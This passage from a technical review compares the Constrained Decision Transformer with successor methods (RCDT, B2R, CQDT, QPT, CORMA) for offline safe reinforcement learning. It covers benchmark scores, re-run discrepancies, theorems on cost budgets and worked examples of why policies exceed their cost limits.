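| Simulator | CDT: reward, cost | CDT: tasks within limit | Safe-only cloning: reward, cost | Safe-only cloning: tasks within limit |
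|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.54, 1.06 | 9 of 21 | 0.34, 0.75 | 17 of 21 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.68, 1.04 | 5 of 8 | 0.52, 0.82 | 6 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42, 0.80 | 7 of 9 | 0.18, 0.58 | 8 of 9 |

CDT's average cost is slightly over the limit in two of the three simulators. In SafetyGymnasium, CDT met the limit on all five speed-limit tasks, with an average cost of 0.41. The other 16 tasks had an average cost of 1.26, and CDT met the limit on only four of them.

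In BulletSafetyGym, CDT stayed within the limit on all five tasks from its original paper but exceeded it on the three new ones, Ball-Run, Ball-Circle and Ant-Circle. The 2023 result therefore held up on new recordings of the same tasks, but not on similar tasks. Across all 33 tasks outside the original five, CDT met the limit on 16.

The two MetaDrive tasks where CDT broke the limit inflate its average reward. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) point out in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* that these were among its highest-reward tasks. Counting only the seven safe tasks, its average drops from 0.42 to 0.29, which is still more than safe-only cloning earned.

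Liu and colleagues write in the DSRL paper that CDT outperforms safe-only cloning on most tasks. Whether it does depends on how reward is weighed against safety. The CDT paper ranks any safe policy above any unsafe one, then ranks safe policies by reward and unsafe ones by cost. Under that rule, the DSRL scores put CDT ahead on 20 of the 38 tasks, a narrow majority, and cloning ahead on 17, with one tie. In SafetyGymnasium, cloning leads by 12 tasks to 8.

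This count does not reflect that safe-only cloning, like pruning, has to be redone for each new limit. Safe-only cloning also needs enough safe data, as Koirala and colleagues note. An operator with one fixed budget might still reasonably prefer it, despite some loss of reward.

DSRL also includes tools for making its datasets worse. When Liu and colleagues thinned the data, most methods incurred more cost, but CDT still performed well. In another test, they removed the higher-reward half of the trajectories in the lower half of the cost range, so most of the remaining high-reward examples were also high-cost. The methods then tended to earn more reward and incur more cost on the BulletSafetyGym tasks. Good results on the standard datasets therefore depend on those datasets containing plenty of safe, high-reward examples.

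### A re-run in 2026

Bai and colleagues reran CDT with its released code and recommended settings. It was a baseline for their own method, RCDT, so they had no particular reason to make it look good. They covered 34 of the 38 tasks, leaving out the four Button tasks in SafetyGymnasium. CDT had failed all four in DSRL, with costs between 1.57 and 1.68.

This omission makes the SafetyGymnasium results look more alike than they are, with published average costs of 1.06 in DSRL and 1.09 in the re-run. On the 17 tasks that both cover, the DSRL average is 0.93, so CDT did noticeably worse in the re-run.

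| Simulator | DSRL, same tasks: reward, cost | Within limit | Re-run: reward, cost | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (17 tasks) | 0.58, 0.93 | 9 | 0.55, 1.09 | 9 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.68, 1.04 | 5 | 0.61, 0.77 | 7 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.42, 0.80 | 7 | 0.40, 0.95 | 7 |

In BulletSafetyGym, the cost instead fell well below the limit, and some reward was lost too. Overall, CDT met the limit on 23 of the 34 tasks, compared with 21 of the same tasks in DSRL. On six tasks, it met the limit in only one of the two sets of results.

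| Task | Normalised cost in DSRL | Normalised cost in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle2 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| PointPush1 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| PointPush2 | 0.65 | 1.69 |
| BallRun | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| BallCircle | 1.07 | 0.94 |

Some of these results were close to the budget, but those for the two Push tasks were not. Gong and colleagues reprint the DSRL scores with standard deviations, giving 0.65 ± 0.03 for PointPush2. The re-run's score of 1.69 is more than 30 standard deviations higher. Whatever the printed spread measures, it greatly understates how much the result can change when another group trains the model.

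A single task's score is therefore poor evidence about CDT, even when it looks well under the cost limit. If a new method beats CDT by a few tenths on one task, the difference may come from the particular run. Patterns that appear in both sets of results are more reliable. In both, CDT stayed within the cost limit on all five speed-limit tasks and exceeded it on the two Car circle tasks in SafetyGymnasium. On MetaDrive's medium road with dense traffic, its cost was 2.41 in DSRL and 2.51 in the re-run.

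### An application to traffic signals

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) adapts CDT to traffic signals that clear a route for emergency vehicles. A dispatcher enters a reward target to express the urgency of the trip, and a budget for delay to other traffic. The cost at each step is the total length of the queues. The training loss includes an extra term for predicting cost, with a weight of 0.1. A limit on the average is suitable for delay, as it is for motor wear.

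The data may not be a demanding test of the budget, though. The paper describes a trade-off in which clearing the road quickly creates long queues on the side streets. Yet it reports a correlation of −0.73 between reward and cost across episodes, which means faster trips tended to come with shorter queues. If that pattern holds, a controller that sought only reward would usually keep the queues down too.

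## Why the budget can be missed and what later methods change

Liu and colleagues end their paper with five limitations. The transformer needs a lot of computing power, the method requires immediate readings of reward and cost, unsuitable targets can do harm, safety is not rigorously guaranteed, and zero violations are hard to achieve. These are mostly symptoms, and they don't explain why a policy trained on exact cost labels exceeds its budget. Later papers propose several causes and a remedy for each.

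### Too few matching recordings

Bai and colleagues look at coverage, meaning how often the recorded data contain trajectories that match the requested target pair. They assume unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy. Under those assumptions, plain training on labelled recordings gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(F(s)\mid s,a)}{P(F(s)\mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the recordings, and $F(s)$ is the reward and cost still requested in state $s$. The trained policy starts from the recorded frequency of each action and raises it if the action made the requested outcome more likely.

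Their theorem limits how far the average reward return, $J_R$, can fall short of the requested one, $F_R$:

$$\mathbb{E}[F_R(s_1)]-J_R\le C\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $C$ is a fixed constant. The coverage $\alpha$ means that, from every starting state, the recorded behaviour has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of ending with exactly the requested pair. Here $\varepsilon$ has a new meaning. It is an upper bound on the probability, at each step, that the reward, cost or next state deviates from a deterministic rule. The theorem also requires the requested reward and cost to be reduced at each step by the amounts received, as they are when CDT runs.

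The $1/\alpha$ term arises because flukes make up a larger share of the matching episodes when the requested pair is rare. If 1 in 100 recorded episodes ends with the requested pair, and 1 in 1,000 does so because of a fluke at some step, then a tenth of the matching episodes are flukes. The $H^2$ term arises because a deviation can happen at any of $H$ steps and can change the sum of $H$ rewards.

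With ε = 0.001, α = 0.01 and H = 200, the bound is 0.001 × 102 × 40,000 = 4,080, before multiplying by the constant. This guarantees nothing, because an episode of 200 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step can't have a total cost above 200. Bringing the bound down to 10 would require an ε of about 2.5 in a million. Requiring an exact match is also a problem. If rewards vary continuously, the probability of any exact return is normally zero, so α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem is more useful as a guide to which factors matter than as a guarantee.

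The cost inequality has the same form, with $F_C-J_C$ on the left, so it limits how far the cost falls *below* its target. A policy with a target of 10 and an actual cost of 150 satisfies it, because the left side is −140. The appendix proves only the reward inequality and describes the cost proof as analogous. The main steps of the reward proof also work for the absolute size of the gap, so the same argument should limit overshoot. The proof adds an error allowance to the probability of every action sequence but mistakenly counts it only once when summing over sequences. Bounding the total probability of a deviation would probably fix this.

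The theorem also does not cover relabelling, which CDT uses to handle requests that no recording matches. It therefore explains the failures of a Decision Transformer with an added cost input better than it explains CDT's.

Some experimental evidence supports the role of coverage. Bai and colleagues deleted the highest-reward recordings from five speed-limit tasks and retrained CDT. Deleting 30 per cent raised its cost on all five. On HalfCheetah, the normalised cost rose from 0.04 on the full data to 0.48, 0.65 and 1.64 with 20, 30 and 40 per cent deleted. But on Walker2d, the cost rose to 0.86 and then dropped to 0.00 at the largest deletion.

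Their remedy, RCDT, keeps CDT's inputs and changes the training loss in three ways. It weights each trajectory by

$$W_\tau=\exp(aR(\tau))\;\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(g(c_{\lim}-C(\tau))\big),$$

where $a$ and $g$ set the sensitivity to reward and cost. The sigmoid is a smooth switch that falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost passes the reference level $c_{\lim}$. RCDT also rewards actions with high estimated future reward and penalises those with high estimated future cost. The penalty grows when the estimated cost exceeds a training reference, which Bai and colleagues set to 10 throughout, and shrinks when it is lower. Users can still choose a different budget for each run.

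This brings back the value estimates and adaptive penalty that CDT was designed to avoid. Weighting also can't supply missing behaviour. The weights depend only on a trajectory's total reward and cost, so all trajectories with the same starting request and totals get the same weight. In the idealised formula above, this makes the first action the same with or without weighting. Any benefit there has to come from making a limited network more accurate on the better trajectories.

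RCDT met the limit on 29 of 34 tasks, compared with 23 for CDT in the same re-run. It exceeded the limit on PointGoal2 (with a cost of 1.78), CarGoal2 (1.62), CarCircle1 (2.14), CarCircle2 (2.46) and AntCircle (1.19). Five of the 29 successes had costs of 0.98 or 0.99, close enough to the limit that another run might change the count. RCDT also had some advantages in training, because Bai and colleagues tuned the weight on its reward estimates separately for each environment and trained it for 200,000 steps, twice the number in CDT's published settings.

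The component tests used three speed-limit tasks, and CDT already stayed within the cost limit on all of them. Adding the weights and reward estimates raised both reward and cost, and the cost penalty then lowered the cost. On Hopper, reward rose from 0.61 to 0.80, while cost rose from 0.22 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.45. These tests clarify what each part does, but they don't show which part repairs a policy that breaks the limit.

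### A goal and a limit

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes missed budgets to CDT treating its reward and cost targets the same way. Reward should be increased, whereas cost only has to stay below a limit. Yet CDT's ordinary recordings train it to match a cost target. A user who enters a budget of 10 is therefore asking for behaviour like that in the few recordings with costs near 10, even though lower-cost recordings would also satisfy the limit.

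The paper's method, B2R, first deletes every trajectory whose cost exceeds the budget. It then adds $\kappa-C(\tau)$ to every cost-to-go in each remaining trajectory, so that each trajectory's cost-to-go starts at κ, and leaves the reward labels unchanged. CDT uses the same cost offset in relabelling, but applies it only to copies of the best trajectory within a budget and also raises the reward request.

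The toy dataset from earlier shows the difference at a budget of 12. The pairs give the reward and cost requested at the start.

| Recording | In CDT's training data | In B2R's training data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 5 | 60, 12 |
| B | 75, 10, plus copies such as 90, 12 | 75, 12 |
| C | 90, 20 | deleted |
| D | 95, 30 | deleted |

The criticism of CDT is only partly right, because CDT already treats cost more like a limit in its relabelled copies. B2R treats cost as a limit consistently. It also deletes C and D, so no whole trajectory above the budget is left to imitate.

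B2R met the limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks, failing only on CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and AntCircle. Its average reward on the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks was 0.42, below CDT's 0.54, but CDT earned some of its reward by exceeding the limit on 12 of them. The next table leaves out the four Button tasks so that B2R and RCDT can be compared on the same 34. Each cell gives average reward, average normalised cost and the number of tasks within the limit.

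| Simulator | CDT, re-run | RCDT | B2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (17 tasks) | 0.55, 1.09, 9 | 0.59, 0.95, 13 | about 0.50, 0.71, 15 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 0.61, 0.77, 7 | 0.63, 0.68, 7 | 0.62, 0.50, 7 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.40, 0.95, 7 | 0.69, 0.71, 9 | 0.72, 0.62, 9 |

B2R stays further below the limit but gives up some reward in SafetyGymnasium. In MetaDrive, both successors earn far more reward than CDT at a lower cost. All three methods fail on the two Car circle tasks and AntCircle. On CarCircle2, even a policy cloned only from safe recordings has a cost of 3.38 times the budget, so unsafe examples can't be the whole problem there. The B2R paper attributes this to a shortage of recordings that show precise control near the boundary.

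An alternative to B2R is to give CDT a stricter target than the real budget. The B2R paper tested targets of 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the budget on four tasks. Stricter targets generally lowered the cost on the three tasks where CDT was already within the limit. On the fourth, MetaDrive's medium road with average traffic, the cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 whatever the target. CDT had scored 0.75 on that task in DSRL and 0.89 in the 2026 re-run, so the B2R paper's runs may have been unusually bad.

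The shift itself seems to matter, because without it costs rose on nearly all of nine test tasks, even though the unsafe trajectories were still removed. B2R also changes how the transformer encodes the order of steps. Undoing that change hurt performance on several tasks, so the shift doesn't account for all of the improvement over CDT.

Data coverage remains a problem for B2R. With only 5 per cent of the safe recordings, its cost was 2.50 on BallCircle and 2.37 on DroneCircle, but both were back under 1 with 20 per cent.

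B2R doesn't guarantee safety either. Its theorem states that the cost probably stays within the budget if the policy's implicit cost predictions are accurate and leave a safety margin. But the proof only limits the cost to the budget plus half the margin. With a budget of 10 and a margin of 2, that allows a cost of 11.

B2R is also less flexible than CDT, because it needs κ before training. κ determines which trajectories to delete and how far to shift the rest. An appendix describes a workaround in which a separate dataset is prepared for each of several budgets and one model is trained on the merged data. The paper tested this on three tasks with budgets of 10, 20 and 40.

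| Task | Cost at budget 10 | Cost at budget 20 | Cost at budget 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy road, sparse traffic | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| BallCircle | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| AntVelocity | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The shared model and the models trained separately for each budget met the same eight of the nine limits. So one B2R model can handle several budgets, at least when the designer lists them in advance. The experiment didn't test budgets between the listed ones, such as 15 or 30, which CDT is meant to handle.

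### When a good outcome was luck

A policy that imitates successful recordings can fail even with plenty of matching data, because some of those recordings succeeded by luck. Suppose a driver can wait behind a lorry, for a reward of 5 and a cost of 0, or overtake on a blind bend, for a reward of 10. Overtaking has a cost of 0 nine times out of ten and a cost of 100 otherwise. The recordings contain equal numbers of both choices.

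A user with a budget of 5 asks for a reward of 10 at a cost of 0. Every matching recording shows an overtake that happened to incur no cost, so the policy always overtakes, at an average cost of 10. It exceeds the budget because each label records the outcome of one episode, while the budget applies to the average over many. More data from the same drivers wouldn't help, since 45 per cent of the recordings already match the request.

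CDT's density filter wouldn't remove the lucky episodes, because they are common. B2R's filter would make the problem worse by deleting the episodes that ended in accidents, which would make overtaking look safe. Liu and colleagues leave highly random environments outside their paper's scope.

An accurate estimate of average future cost would give overtaking a cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is over the budget. This is a good reason for RCDT to bring back cost estimates, despite the errors they can introduce. But Bai and colleagues didn't vary the randomness of the simulators, so their results don't show how much of CDT's excess cost comes from luck.

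### Joining parts of different recordings

Imitation can also miss good behaviour that the data contain only in pieces. Suppose two recordings pass through the same state halfway.

| Recording | First half: reward, cost | Second half: reward, cost | Total: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40, 2 | 10, 8 | 50, 10 |
| Y | 10, 8 | 40, 2 | 50, 10 |

Following X to the midpoint and then Y, which researchers call stitching, would earn 80 at a cost of 4. CDT has no example that links a request for (80, 4) to the start of X, because X's label is (50, 10). If the policy did follow X to the midpoint, the remaining request would be (40, 2), which matches the second half of Y. The main difficulty is choosing the right start. Relabelling doesn't help, because it pairs an impossible request with one whole recording. For a request of (80, 10), it would teach the network to copy all of X or all of Y.

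Wang and Zhou (2025) make this criticism of CDT in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* and propose the Constrained Q-learning Decision Transformer (CQDT). It relabels trajectories using learned value functions, which estimate the future reward and cost from a given state. In the example, a good value function would have learned from Y that the midpoint can lead to a further 40 reward at a cost of 2. CQDT could then relabel the start of X as (80, 4), and the network would learn the better start. Wang and Zhou report that CQDT outperforms several baselines on a range of offline safe learning tasks. However, the labels are no longer exact. If the value function underestimates the cost of the second half, the new label will show a lower cost than the policy can achieve.

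Hu and colleagues' method, QPT, also uses value estimates for stitching. Like RCDT, it adds estimated reward and cost to the training loss. When the policy runs, QPT uses the same estimates to rule out actions that would break the limit and choose the most rewarding of the rest. SaFormer used a critic in a similar way in 2023. QPT keeps CDT's relabelling, but users don't have to tune the targets by hand. Hu and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms strong baselines across the 38 DSRL tasks and adapts to different budgets without retraining.

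QPT trains two networks to estimate reward and two to estimate cost. When computing training targets for reward, it uses the smaller of the two predictions, which is a sensible precaution against overestimation. The printed formula also uses the smaller prediction for cost, which looks wrong for a safety method because it favours underestimation. Using the larger prediction would be more cautious.

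### More than one limit

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, October 2026), the newest successor, addresses tasks with several budgets at once, such as separate limits on collisions and energy use. Ni, You and colleagues tested CDT on combinations of budgets absent from the training data and found severe violations. They scored each policy by its largest ratio of cost to budget across all the limits, so a low cost on one couldn't offset an excess on another.

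Extra limits also make CDT slower, because each adds an input to every step. With one limit, a window of ten steps contains about 40 items, and with three it contains about 60. A transformer compares every item with the others, so the computation for these comparisons grows by a factor of about (60/40)² = 2.25. CORMA replaces the transformer with Mamba, a type of network whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the input. Ni and colleagues report that CORMA chooses actions with 37 per cent lower latency than Decision Transformer methods. Replacing only the transformer reduced CDT's violations but didn't bring every cost within its limit.

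CORMA therefore also changes how the reward target is set. A separate network for each limit predicts a distribution of achievable rewards, and a router network weights each prediction. CORMA multiplies the weighted distributions together, samples a reward target from the result and passes it to the network that chooses the action. This directly addresses the risk that a user asks for too much reward.

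The combination still depends on good weights. Suppose one limit allows a reward of about 80 and a stricter one allows about 40. If the predictions for the two limits are equally certain and get equal weight, the combined distribution centres on about 60, which is too high for the stricter limit. The router has to learn to give the stricter limit's prediction nearly all the weight.
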